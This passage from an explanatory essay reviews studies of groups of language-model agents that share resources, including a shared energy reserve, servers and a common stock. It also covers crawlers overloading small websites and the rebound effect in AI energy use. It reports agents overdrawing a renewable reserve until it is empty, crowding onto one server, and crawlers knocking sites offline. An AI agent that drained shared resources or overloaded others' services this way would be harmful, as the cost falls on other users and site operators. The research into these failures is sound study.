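Some of the tasks should be of kinds the agent never saw in training, because a model can learn how long familiar problems usually take without being able to judge a new one. If the agent beats the simple rule on those tasks, even when its total compute includes a fair share of the compute used to train it, it can manage its own budget. Until someone shows that, a designer with a long queue of tasks has good reason to set a limit for each.

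## Do better-reasoning agents look after a shared resource?

An agent that manages its own budget perfectly can still run down a shared resource. The five pump controllers did so because they calculated correctly but left out the harm to their neighbours. Some resources regrow, though, so even a selfish agent has a reason to hold back today if it will need the resource tomorrow. Better reasoning might help agents do this, and researchers have been testing the idea on groups of language models.

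Much of this work builds on GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which groups of language-model agents share a renewable resource. Most groups failed to preserve it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report that later studies cover how agents form norms, what happens when some agents have more power than others, and mechanisms for sustaining cooperation. They also report that stronger reasoning has not reliably made agents cooperate. In their own experiment, they examine when a group starts to overuse the resource and whether it could have avoided this under the same rules.

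### Four households and one reserve

Each of four agents acts, in effect, for a household that generates electricity by day and uses it at night. The household has 7.25 kWh to spare in the daytime and needs 10 kWh at night, so it falls 2.75 kWh short even if it stores the whole surplus in its own battery. The agent can draw the rest from a reserve that all four share, or switch off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand. It can also give some of the daytime surplus to the reserve. The grid supplies whatever is still missing, at a high price.

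The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts half full. If it contains *S* and its capacity is *K*, each day it regrows by

*r* · *S* · (1 − *S*/*K*)

This is zero when the reserve is empty or full, and largest when it is half full. With *r* at 0.611, the lowest rate in the experiment, the reserve regains 9.17 kWh a day from 30 kWh but only 5.1 kWh a day from 10 kWh. Heavy use and deep discharge also reduce *K*.

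The prompt told each agent to keep its own supply going throughout the run. It warned that drawing heavily would lower the reserve's capacity "for everyone, including you", but didn't ask the agent to protect the reserve or to cooperate. The agent could see the reserve's level and expected inflow. It couldn't talk to the other three agents or see what they had drawn, and it didn't know that the run would last 24 rounds.

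The four main conditions differed only in *r*, which the researchers set so that the households' combined shortfall of 11 kWh was 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 times the fastest possible regrowth. Every run used four copies of one model. The researchers tested three models, with ten runs per model in each of the four main conditions and two extra ones, for a total of 180 runs.

The main measure, the reserve gap, is how far the reserve falls below the level at which it grows fastest, as a share of that level, averaged over the run. If that level is 30 kWh and the reserve ends a night at 15 kWh, the gap for that night is 0.5.

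| Model | Demand 0.8 | Demand 1.0 | Demand 1.1 | Demand 1.2 | Demand 1.2, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 | 0.463 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.102 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 | 0.581 |

The reserve held as long as regrowth could cover demand. Beyond that point all three models overdrew it, and at 1.2, 29 of the 30 runs with low reasoning effort left it effectively empty. As a result, at least 93% of the households' emergency grid energy use came in the second half of the run. Slow regrowth did not cause the overdraw, since the gaps were even larger, from 0.63 to 0.72, when the researchers raised *r* to 0.9 and raised demand to match.

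More reasoning effort helped one model out of three. Gemini's gap fell by more than chance could explain, though its average reserve still dipped below the level at which it grows fastest. The gap rose slightly for GPT and Grok, but those increases could easily be chance. The test used one prompt and three models, none of them among the strongest of October 2026, so we can't tell whether a stronger model would do what Gemini did. The results are evidence against the idea that every model will look after the reserve if it thinks for longer.

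### Patience would have been enough

At 1.2, the households needed 11 kWh a night and the reserve could regrow 9.17 kWh, so they could have saved the reserve if each had switched off only a little under half a kilowatt-hour a night.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues deduct one point for each kilowatt-hour a household buys from the grid and half a point for each one it switches off. If every household switches off half a kilowatt-hour each night, each loses 0.25 points a night indefinitely. If every household draws its full shortfall from the reserve, none loses any points for about two weeks. The reserve is then empty and can't regrow, so each household switches off the 2.75 kWh it lacks and loses about 1.4 points a night.

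If each night counts 5% less than the one before, a household loses about 5 points in total through restraint and about 13 through draining the reserve. If each night counts 20% less, it loses 1.25 points through restraint and only about 0.3 through draining, so a very impatient group would be right to drain the reserve.

The researchers calculated two benchmarks of this kind. The "social planner" chooses one policy for all four households to get the best joint score. Under "open access", each household chooses whatever is best for itself, given what the others do. Both benchmarks depend on a weight γ. When γ is 0.95, each night counts 5% less than the one before.

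At a γ of 0.95, there is no gap under either benchmark. At 0.90, the planner still keeps the reserve, but selfish households with open access drain it, with gaps of 0.356 and 0.582 in the two scarce conditions. A household that saves energy shares the benefit with three others, so it needs more patience to save for itself than for the group. At 0.94 and above, households are patient enough to save for either reason, and a selfish household protects the reserve to use it later.

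The models' gaps are close to those of open access at a γ between 0.90 and 0.92, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the groups behaved like impatient optimisers. They don't claim to have measured impatience inside the models, and they say that limited planning, a poor grasp of regrowth or a failure to coordinate could produce the same pattern.

A rule with no foresight, "every night, draw whatever you are short of", describes Grok's behavior more simply. Under the paper's equations, this rule gives gaps of about 0.355 at 1.1, 0.58 at 1.2 and 0.72 in the fast-regrowth condition. Grok's gaps were 0.355, 0.576 and 0.717. Impatience fits the fast-regrowth result badly, because open access at 0.90 has a gap of only 0.193 in that condition. So Grok may not have been weighing the present against the future.

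Grok was also willing to use less electricity. Once the reserve was empty, its four households were short by a total of 11 kWh a night for about ten nights, or more than 100 kWh. They bought only 28 kWh from the grid over the whole run, so they must have switched off most of the rest. If they had made a small part of that saving earlier, the reserve would have kept going.

The planner benchmark is good evidence that the groups could have avoided the loss, since one working policy is enough to show it. The claim about selfish households is less secure, because the researchers found only an approximate equilibrium, considered only policies that never change during the run, and assumed that the run never ends.

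### When agents don't know the capacity

The households could see how much was left, but the agents in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) know neither the capacity of the resource nor how many others want it. In each round, seven agents simultaneously decide whether to ask for a place, and the system overloads if more ask than there are places. Johnson's examples include electric cars at charging stations and medical devices on one wireless channel.

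The agents run on GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models with 124 to 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Each model reads a series of digits, the numbers of agents that asked in recent rounds, and predicts the next one without reasoning about the game. Code outside the model adds up the probabilities the model gives to numbers within capacity. An agent with a "follower" disposition asks with that total probability, and one with the opposite disposition does the reverse.

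Johnson compared five populations. In the simplest, the agents are identical and neither learn nor form groups. In the others, agents learn, have different models, or both, and in the most elaborate they also form "tribes" with others of similar disposition. When there were places for fewer than about half the agents, the simplest population overloaded the system least. With more places, the populations with both learning and different models did best. He concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should give all the cars the same cheap software.

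The simplest population had a large advantage, though. It is a calculation rather than a group of language models, and each agent in it asks with a probability equal to places divided by agents. With one place and seven agents, each asks one time in seven, and the system overloads in 26% of rounds. The most elaborate population, whose agents didn't have that ratio, overloaded it in 91.5%. So the comparison is between agents given the right answer and agents that have to find it. The cheap software in Johnson's city would have to know how many cars and chargers there are.

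The overload rate also leaves out the other way to fail, which is to leave places unused. With five places, the simplest population overloads in 36% of rounds and the elaborate ones almost never do. But in the population with tribes, around three or four agents ask however many places there are, so with six places it avoids overload partly by leaving two or three empty.

The experiment shows that learning can make identical agents do worse, since the population that added only learning did worst under scarcity. It provides little evidence about better reasoning, because none of the five populations reasons better than another. It also doesn't test Neyman's theorem about players with small memories, because the simplest agents can't retaliate.

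In a companion study of larger models, Mori and Johnson gave each agent the missing facts (the number of players and the capacity) and asked it to score as many points as possible. With four agents and two places, the large models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8%. Four agents tossing fair coins would overload it in 31.25%.

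The coin is a good standard for judging the system's safety, but not for judging these agents, who were playing for themselves. An agent scores a point by asking when there is room or staying away when there isn't, and otherwise loses one. If four selfish players randomise so that asking and staying away have the same expected score, each asks about 65% of the time and they overload the system in 57% of rounds. Compared with these players, the small models did about as well as one could expect, and only the large models' result needs further explanation.

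Mori and Johnson suggest that more capable models reason alike and so act together. They also warn that the runs with large and small models differed in other ways, including the personalities that the prompts gave the agents. In another set-up, with three large models and one place, the two sentences of the prompt that set the personality mattered more than model size did in the comparison of large and small models. Three "cautious" agents overloaded the system in 25% of rounds, three "trend-followers" in 81% and three "optimists" in 89%.

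The researchers sorted 154 agents into three types by behaviour. The most cautious quarter asked least often and went an average of 73 rounds in a row without getting a place. Unlike the coin, none of the three types asked at a steady rate that matched the capacity.

### Nine jobs and two servers

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, separate the effect of missing information from the effect of agents acting alike. Each agent has one job to finish before a deadline and can send it to server A, send it to server B, or wait. Server A has recovered from an outage, but the shared status report is two rounds old and still lists its capacity as zero.

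Agents can find out whether server A has recovered only if one of them tries it. In a test where no agent had yet succeeded there, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 never chose A in the 1,152 decisions they made without being told it might recover. When they were given a 69-word description of how A's capacity could change and a report showing when each server was last observed, Luna's agents chose A 58% of the time and Haiku's 99%. With a more compact report, the same description had almost no effect. So these agents had been missing the fact that A could recover, and they used it once the report made clear how old the observations were.

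The next test began when one agent had already succeeded at A and the others had a record of it. Nine jobs remained, with time for one more attempt. Server A could take six and server B two. If *m* agents choose A and *b* choose B, the number of jobs completed is

min(*m*, 6) + min(*b*, 2)

Sending seven requests to server A and two to server B would complete eight jobs, the most possible. Sending all nine to A completes six and leaves B idle. Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sent all or nearly all their valid requests to A. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured the smaller server and completed 4.88 jobs on average.

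No agent was being generous to the others. If the other eight go to A, an agent that joins them has a six-in-nine chance of finishing its job, while one that goes to B is certain to finish. Nine selfish agents who knew these numbers could each choose A with 81% probability and complete 7.29 jobs between them on average. But these agents all read the same prompt, so the other eight shared any reason one of them had for choosing A. The forty parcel firms that used the same route planner had the same problem.

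The remedy was to make the agents' prompts differ. Ezaki and colleagues added a random number to each prompt, with no instruction about how to use it. In one version all nine agents in a group had the same number, and in another each agent had a different one. The table gives the average number of jobs completed.

| Model | No number | Same number for the group | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
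| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The last two columns used the same prompts, distributed differently among the groups. Sol's agents chose A 160 times out of 216 with shared numbers and 158 times with different ones, yet they completed two more jobs per group when the numbers differed. This is strong evidence that the agents were wasting capacity by acting alike, rather than by choosing badly on average.

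More reasoning didn't by itself prevent the crowding. Sol and Opus, with medium reasoning effort, crowded onto A just as Haiku did with little or none. Haiku still chose A every time when told that nine agents remained, so not knowing the number of competitors doesn't explain its choice. An explicit rule did work for Haiku and Sol. It sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to B and all the others to A, and the groups completed 7.46 jobs on average.

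The crowding also did no harm when there was slack. With six jobs left instead of nine, or with time for a second attempt, the agents finished every job that could be finished, even though nearly all of them chose A first. A designer who can't make the agents differ can sometimes give them more time instead.

### Larger groups and no agreement

Random numbers are a substitute for an agreement, which none of the agents described so far could make. Being unable to agree matters more when there are more agents. To avoid the expense of running hundreds of models at once, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked each model to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a short program that plays the game for it.

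They did this with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Half the prompts asked for a selfish strategy and half for a collective one, which puts the group first. In the resource game, a restrained player takes half of an equal share of the stock and a greedy one takes a whole share. The stock grows back completely if everyone is restrained, but if everyone is greedy in the first round, nothing is left for the other nineteen rounds.

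Instructions to put the group first didn't always lead to good results for the group. In groups of 64, Gemini's collective strategies reached only half of the possible welfare in this game, even with no selfish players. Claude's and GPT's collective strategies did well at every group size as long as enough of the players were collective.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each choose a model and an attitude, compare results, and tend to copy whoever did better. Besides the resource game, they used a public-goods game, in which all contributions are doubled and shared equally, and a game in which at least half the players must contribute to prevent a disaster. The table shows the final outcomes, with welfare scaled from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best.

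| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |

Part of the reason, as in other commons problems, is that each player bears less of the damage in a larger group. A player who contributes £1 to the public good gets 50p back in a group of four and 3p in a group of 64. Another reason is imitation. If half the users are collective, one in sixteen groups of four will be entirely collective by chance. Those groups will do well, and others will copy them. A group of 64 will almost never be entirely collective by chance, so nobody sees how such a group would do.

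The simulated users care only about results and can't change the rules, whereas real users have habits and loyalties and can complain to the company that sold them the assistant. The finding is best taken as a warning about what happens when users in large anonymous groups copy whoever is most successful. The selfish strategies spread because they got better results, so the finding isn't evidence about reasoning.

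Letting agents talk is the obvious remedy, and it worked well for the people in Ostrom's experiments. But agents spend resources on talking. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, built a simulation that counts this. Five language-model agents live on a stock of energy. They earn more by answering exam questions, and every token they generate uses some up. If *T* is the number of tokens and *S* the model's size in billions of parameters, the charge is

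0.015 · *T* · √*S*

Using 4,000 tokens takes 120 units of energy from a model with 4 billion parameters and 180 from one with 9 billion. A correct answer earns 200, 500 or 800 units, depending on difficulty. Agents who answer the same question correctly split the reward, so they can earn more by answering different questions. An agent that runs out of energy stops until another agent donates some.

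Each day began with a discussion in which every agent recommended an action to every other. When the agents were self-interested, they clashed over the same question 12.8 times per run with the discussion and 21 times without it. Yet they survived longer without it, because the discussion used more energy than the better coordination saved. The model with 8 billion parameters stayed active for 27 of the 30 days instead of 14, and the one with 9 billion for nearly 16 instead of 5. Some of the extra clashes happened because more agents were still active.

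The three smaller models, with about 4 billion parameters each, stayed active throughout and gained more energy than they used. The two larger ones ran out of energy in every run. They lost more energy per token, which explains much of the difference but not all of it. When Hansen and colleagues deducted the same amount per token from every model, all five survived, but the larger two still used the most energy and gained the least per unit used.

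Prompting agents to maximise the whole group's energy made things worse in one respect. The smaller models donated energy to revive the larger ones, which used it inefficiently and ran out again. None of the five agents now gained as much energy as it used, and two of the smaller ones sometimes ran out too. An agent trying to help the group still has to estimate where energy will help most.

The experiment is too limited to show whether talk is generally worth the tokens it uses. It had five runs per setting, used no model above 9 billion parameters, and had every agent advise every other. A single message proposing who should take which question would use far fewer tokens. None of these studies tested the arrangement that worked best with people, in which the group talks first and then sets up its own system of fines.

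### Crawlers on small websites

Outside the laboratory, the cost often falls on people other than the agents. AI companies collect training data with crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically. Willis and colleagues report that crawlers competing to download from small code-hosting sites have accidentally taken some of them down by overwhelming them with requests, as many machines do in a distributed denial-of-service attack. They mention this in one sentence of their introduction and give no traffic figures, so it shows that such overloads happen but not how often or how badly.

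Several of the causes found in the experiments could apply here. A crawler's owner may not know how much traffic the site can take or how many other crawlers are visiting. Even a low limit on each crawler doesn't protect the site if enough of them come, just as a cap on each firm's server time didn't cap the total. If the crawlers all start when new code appears, they arrive together, and their owners have no arrangement for taking turns.

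Patience is less likely to help with web crawling than in the energy experiment, where the four households drained a reserve they would need themselves the following week. A company that needs only one copy of a site's pages loses little if the site is slow afterwards, so even perfect foresight would give it little selfish reason to crawl more slowly. The site's operator pays for the traffic, and regular visitors can't get in.

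The operator can limit total requests, which keeps the server from failing no matter how many crawlers visit. But human visitors then compete with crawlers for the allowed requests, unless the operator can tell them apart.

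## Does saving on each task reduce total consumption?

Suppose the parcel firm finds a way to plan a round with half the electricity. It used to run its planner once each morning. Now that each plan is cheaper, the firm may run the planner again at noon, and a rival that couldn't afford such a planner may buy one. If the number of plans more than doubles, the two firms together use more electricity than before. A planner that minimises the electricity used on each task can't prevent this, because the number of tasks isn't part of the problem it solves. The same is true of the controllers and training methods that shorten a language model's reasoning.

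The rebound effect is the part of an efficiency saving that disappears because people use something more when it becomes cheaper to use. Its size depends mainly on how strongly people respond to the lower price.

### How much extra use cancels the saving

Economists call that response the elasticity of demand, ε. If it is the same at every price, halving the price multiplies the number of tasks by 2^ε. If the energy per task halves too, then

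total energy after / total energy before = ½ · 2^ε

| Elasticity | Number of tasks | Total energy | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 0.71 | 41% |
| 1 | 2 times | 1.00 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times | 1.41 | 183% |

The last column shows the share of the expected saving that extra use cancels. With an elasticity of 0.5, the firm expects to save 50% but saves only 29%, so it loses 41% of the expected saving. If the share is 100%, the firm saves nothing, and above 100% total use rises, which economists call backfire.

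The calculation assumes that the price of a task falls by the same proportion as the energy it uses, and often it won't. Suppose electricity makes up a tenth of the price, and a better power supply halves only the electricity. The price then falls by just 5%. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, the number of tasks rises by only 8%, and total energy falls to 54% of its old level. An algorithm that needs half as many hours on the same chips saves on chips and buildings as well as electricity, so the price can fall by nearly half, and the rebound is much larger. Most of the savings in AI so far seem to be of this second kind.

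### The dispute since Jevons

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that steam engines had come to need less coal for the same work, yet Britain was burning more coal than ever. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes him calling it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to suppose that economical use of fuel means lower consumption. An engine that burns less coal is worth installing in places where the old one would have lost money.

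Economists took up the argument again around 1980. *A Simple extension of Dematerialization Theory* (2016) reports that Khazzoom and Brookes, like Jevons, thought backfire was inevitable, while others have denied that it happens. The paper itself takes the weaker view that later theoretical work, chiefly by Saunders, makes backfire "at least a reasonable hypothesis".

Estimates for whole economies mostly fall between these positions. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) simulates a 5% improvement in energy efficiency in every sector. The rebound is 30% in the short run and 50% in the long run, so energy use falls by 3.5% at first and 2.5% eventually. For Spain, Guerra and Sancho (2010) put the long-run rebound at 87%, so the same 5% improvement would reduce energy use by only about 0.65%.

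I wouldn't apply these percentages to AI. They come from models of economies that mostly heat buildings, move goods and run factories, and people want only so much of some of those things. A family that insulates its house may keep it a little warmer, but only up to a comfortable temperature. Nobody knows where the limit is for computing, particularly when programs can create work for other programs.

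### What one request uses

Google has published the most detailed figures of any developer. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of the machines that serve the Gemini assistant and compiles figures that other developers had published.

| Request | Energy | Water | Carbon dioxide equivalent | What the figure covers |
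|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt, May 2025 | 0.24 Wh | 0.26 mL | 0.03 g | Chips, host computers, idle machines, cooling and power losses |
| Average ChatGPT query, 2025 | 0.34 Wh | 0.3 mL | none published | OpenAI didn't explain |
| 400-token answer from Mistral's assistant | none listed | 45 mL | 1.14 g | Life-cycle assessment |

Google's figure of 0.24 Wh is enough to run a television for about nine seconds. The AI chips use 0.14 Wh of it, the processors and memory beside them use 0.06, and idle machines and the building's overhead use 0.02 each. Elsworth and colleagues would have reached 0.10 Wh if they had counted only the chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres. Their 0.24 Wh total leaves out training, data storage, the user's own device and the network outside the data centre.

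The carbon figure includes a credit for the clean electricity Google buys, which lowers the emissions counted per kilowatt-hour from 345 grams, the average on the grids where its data centres stand, to 94. Without this credit, the same prompt produces about 0.09 grams, including its share of the emissions from making the hardware. The water figure covers only what the data centres consume for cooling, not what power stations use to generate the electricity. Differences in what is counted probably explain much of the gap between Google's water figure and Mistral's, which is more than 170 times as high, though the models and answer lengths also differ.

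Independent energy figures for short answers now agree fairly well. Elsworth and colleagues cite the research group Epoch AI's estimate of about 0.3 Wh for a typical ChatGPT prompt. *TokWatt* (2026), a database of energy estimates that records what each one includes, gives the same 0.34 Wh as OpenAI, with a range from 0.16 to 0.99. Some older figures were ten times higher. One measurement of BLOOM, a model from 2022, gave 4 Wh per prompt, but its server didn't group requests as a busy commercial service does.

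For heavier work there are far fewer measurements, and the figures are much larger:

| Task | Reference value | Range | Estimates behind the reference value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.16–0.99 | 7 |
| One generated image | 1.2 Wh | 0.63–13 | 3 |
| Longer chat answer | 2.3 Wh | 0.97–3.2 | 3 |
| One task delegated to an agent | 150 Wh | 60–290 | 1 |
| One session with a coding agent | 321 Wh | 41–1,200 | 2 |
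| One developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 Wh | 1,200–5,900 | 2 |

By *TokWatt*'s figures, delegating a task to an agent uses about 440 times as much energy as a short chat answer. The 150 Wh figure for the agent task comes from a single estimate, so it is reliable only to an order of magnitude.

Long reasoning raises energy use even without an agent. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) starts from an earlier estimate of 33.8 Wh for a GPT-5 prompt with high reasoning effort, 10,000 tokens of input and 1,500 of output, which is about as much energy as a hundred short chat answers use. The paper uses relative prices to divide this energy between reading and writing, which gives 0.00178 Wh per token read and 0.01067 Wh per token written. It assumes that rereading text the system has already processed and stored takes a tenth as much energy as reading it the first time.

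Agents may use so much energy because they reread their history at every step. By these numbers, an agent that rereads a 10,000-token history at each of fifty steps would use 890 Wh on reading alone. Storing the processed text would cut that tenfold, to 89 Wh, but an agent that then took 500 steps would use 890 Wh again.

Tests on local machines support the general pattern. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared querying a model directly with using one, two and four agents on five kinds of software task, and energy use generally rose with the complexity of the set-up. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) recorded the energy of 832 runs on a single machine. The median run used between 17 and 98 Wh depending on the type of task, and a run's energy use depended almost entirely on how long it lasted. Failed runs used between 0.94 and 2.9 times as much energy as successful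 ones. *AgentStop* (2026) found that a coding agent could need 50 or 60 calls to its model. No run that went past step 60 produced a correct answer, though they often continued to the maximum number of steps.

### The totals

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5% of the world's consumption, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. Their use had grown by 12% a year over the previous five years. In 2025 it grew by 17% to 485 TWh, and AI-focused data centres' use grew by 50%, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that tracks energy use.

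The agency projected there that the total would reach 950 TWh in 2030. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the agency raised this to 1,000 TWh in its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, with AI-optimised facilities responsible for about three-quarters of the increase. Consumption would have to grow by about 16% a year to reach 1,000 TWh, slightly slower than it grew in 2025. Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion* reports that the agency also expects data centres' carbon emissions to rise by 70% by 2030, because China will still get about half the electricity for its AI data centres from coal and the United States about 60% from natural gas.

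Short chat answers account for very little of the electricity data centres use. ChatGPT reportedly received 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025. At OpenAI's figure of 0.34 Wh each, a year of these prompts would use 0.31 TWh, less than 0.1% of data centres' consumption. If ten million programmers each used coding agents for 250 days a year at *TokWatt*'s reference value, they would use 5.4 TWh, about seventeen times as much but still only about 1% of the total.

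The remainder includes training, video generation and ordinary internet services. The companies that publish the energy used per prompt haven't published how their total divides among these. Google's figure can't be used to calculate the split, because Elsworth and colleagues rank the company's models by average energy per prompt and report the average for the model that serves the middle prompt. This is a sensible measure of a typical prompt, but multiplying it by the number of prompts would give too low a total, because a minority of long prompts can use a large share of the energy.

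### Growth that would have come anyway

Over the year to May 2025, the energy used by Google's median prompt fell by a factor of 33. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to busier machines. The IEA says that energy per AI task across the industry has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. AI-focused data centres still used 50% more electricity in 2025. These figures do not by themselves establish a large backfire, in which efficiency gains cause total consumption to rise.

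The rebound from an efficiency gain is measured by comparing consumption with what it would have been without the gain, not with last year's total. For example, *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) reports that the workload of data centres in general rose by 340% while their energy use rose by only 20% to 70%, so each unit of work needed between 61% and 73% less energy.

The size of the rebound depends on how much of the extra work happened only because computing became cheaper, which the two published numbers don't show. If all of the extra work would have happened anyway, there was no rebound, and without the efficiency gain data centres would have used 4.4 times as much energy as at the start. If none of it would have happened unless computing had become cheaper, the rebound was between 130% and 210%, and the efficiency gain increased total energy use.

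Some of AI's growth surely has other causes. The IEA notes that the major providers reported that their active users tripled and their revenue grew fivefold in a year. New models can also do work that older ones could not do at any price. Many people use AI for free or pay a flat monthly fee, so they benefit from cheaper prompts only indirectly, through looser limits or a model that reasons for longer before it answers.

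But greater efficiency must have caused some of the growth in use too. If a delegated task took 33 times as much energy as it does now, about 5 kWh instead of 150 Wh, and presumably far more chip time, few people would delegate their small jobs. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that cheaper computing goes into larger models, new applications and heavier use. It states two conditions for a direct rebound, an improvement in efficiency and elastic demand for computing. There is plenty of evidence for the improvement, but nobody in this dispute has measured the elasticity.

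*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) presents a simulation as confirmation of the Jevons paradox. When the price of using a model halves, the number of tokens people buy more than doubles, which implies an elasticity above 1. But the simulation's equations determine how its customers behave, so the result follows from the assumptions and isn't evidence about real customers. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) also assumes how customers respond, with price mattering a great deal to independent developers, moderately to consumer chat services, less to business software and hardly at all to uses such as medical diagnosis and driverless cars. That ordering seems plausible, and if it is right, the rebound should shrink as hospitals and factories use a larger share of the computing.

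### Savings elsewhere

A planner usually uses very little energy compared with the vehicles it directs. A litre of diesel contains about 10 kWh, so a 150 Wh planning task saves as much energy as it uses if it cuts diesel use by 15 millilitres, which is about 150 metres of driving in a van that uses 10 litres per 100 kilometres. Measuring only the data centre's consumption leaves out these savings.

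Software has reduced emissions and energy use in some real cases. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (2026) cites a 2017 account of route optimisation at the delivery company UPS, which put the resulting cut in its carbon dioxide emissions at about 100,000 tons a year. In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that a machine-learning system had reduced the energy used to cool a data centre by up to 40%. The DeepMind measurement is more convincing because engineers compared results with the system's recommendations switched on and off. Neither system was a language model, and neither case shows that newer agents, which use more energy, save as much. There is also less room for further savings on cooling. Cooling and other overhead now add only 9% to the energy used by Google's machines, so eliminating all of it would cut the total by about 8%.

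The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, or 3% of the world's final consumption, if companies overcame the barriers to adopting them. That is about 3,600 TWh, more than three times what the agency expects data centres to use in 2030. Much of the saving depends on companies whose equipment isn't yet connected to a network. The IEA also estimates that economic growth due to AI could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, which could cancel the saving. It adds that energy policy and technology will matter much more than either effect.

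Savings elsewhere also have rebounds. If the parcel firm's rounds need less diesel, it can lower its delivery charges, and people will order more parcels. *Expert Assessment* (2025) calls the rebound indirect when the saved money or time goes on something else, as when a household robot frees an afternoon and its owner spends it driving. AI can also make fossil fuels cheaper to extract, which *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) predicts will increase demand for oil and gas and slow the move away from them. The 3,600 TWh is therefore a gross figure, and a fair account would subtract these effects from it, just as it would subtract the diesel saved from the electricity that the planner uses.

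### A model of total use

To predict the total, a model needs the number of users as well as what each of them does. Let *e* be the energy per task, *N* the number of users, *q* the number of tasks per user and *K* the most electricity that the available chips and grid connections allow. Then

*E* = *e* · *N*(*p*) · *q*(*p*), with *E* ≤ *K*

where *N* and *q* both rise as the price *p* falls. *N* also grows for reasons that have nothing to do with price.

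Suppose a hundred firms together used 100 units of energy last year, and thirty more would have started this year anyway. A new algorithm then halves the energy and price of each task. Each firm's demand has a price elasticity of 0.5, and the lower price attracts another twenty firms.

| | Firms | Tasks per firm | Energy per task | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
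| This year without the algorithm | 130 | 1 | 1 | 130 |
| This year with the algorithm | 150 | 1.41 | 0.5 | 106 |

The algorithm has saved 24 of the expected 65 units of energy, a rebound of 63%. Somebody who compares this year with last year sees energy use rise by 6% and wrongly concludes that there was backfire. Studying only the original hundred firms gives a rebound of 41%, which is too low because the sample leaves out the twenty newcomers.

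Suppose that the servers can't draw more than 100 units. Both of this year's totals exceed that limit, so the price stays high enough to discourage some use, and the firms consume 100 units with or without the algorithm. With it, they get twice as many tasks done but save no electricity. This may be close to the present situation. The IEA expects a shortage of the memory that AI chips need to last until at least the end of 2027, and its November outlook says that bottlenecks in chips and power equipment hold down its projection. While these bottlenecks last, the speed of construction may determine total use more than the efficiency of any algorithm. Over a longer period *K* has to be part of the model too, because cheaper tasks may make a new data centre either unnecessary or more profitable.

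*The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) contains one component of such a model, a market for AI computing in which supply and demand determine the price. But it takes the demand curve as given, and the argument about rebound depends on the shape of that curve. A public authority could make the shape matter less by placing a charge on electricity. If the charge kept the price of a task unchanged, the algorithm would reduce this year's total from 130 units to 65.

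A provider of AI models could measure the curve, since it sets its own prices. It could halve the price for a random selection of existing customers and see how much more computing they use over a year. It should count computing rather than prompts, because customers may respond with longer reasoning instead of more questions. To include new customers, it would also have to vary the price between whole regions and have enough spare capacity to meet the added demand. It would then need to find out how much of the extra work had moved from competitors. If computing more than doubled at half the price, even after subtracting that work, an algorithm that halved energy and price together would increase total consumption.

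## Can one number stand for all the costs?

Even a perfect forecast of the electricity that planners use would leave out jammed streets, rutted fields and waiting customers. Most of the models so far include such effects, if at all, by pricing each one and adding it to a single cost term. Critics argue that some costs need separate limits.

### Why put a price on everything?

Anyone who chooses between costs trades one against another, whether or not they write down a rate. Suppose the parcel firm's planner diverts vans around an upper village, which costs the firm £6 a van and spares the residents ten minutes of delay. It won't divert them around a lower village, where a diversion would cost £1 and also spare ten minutes. The planner is paying 60p to avoid a minute of delay in the upper village but won't pay 10p to avoid one in the lower village.

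If the firm cancels one diversion in the upper village and makes five in the lower, it saves £1 and total delay falls by 40 minutes. A planner with a single price for delay would have found this swap. A stated price is also easier to dispute than an instruction to avoid villages "where practicable". If the settings file values a minute of a resident's time at 10p, residents can say that this is too low.

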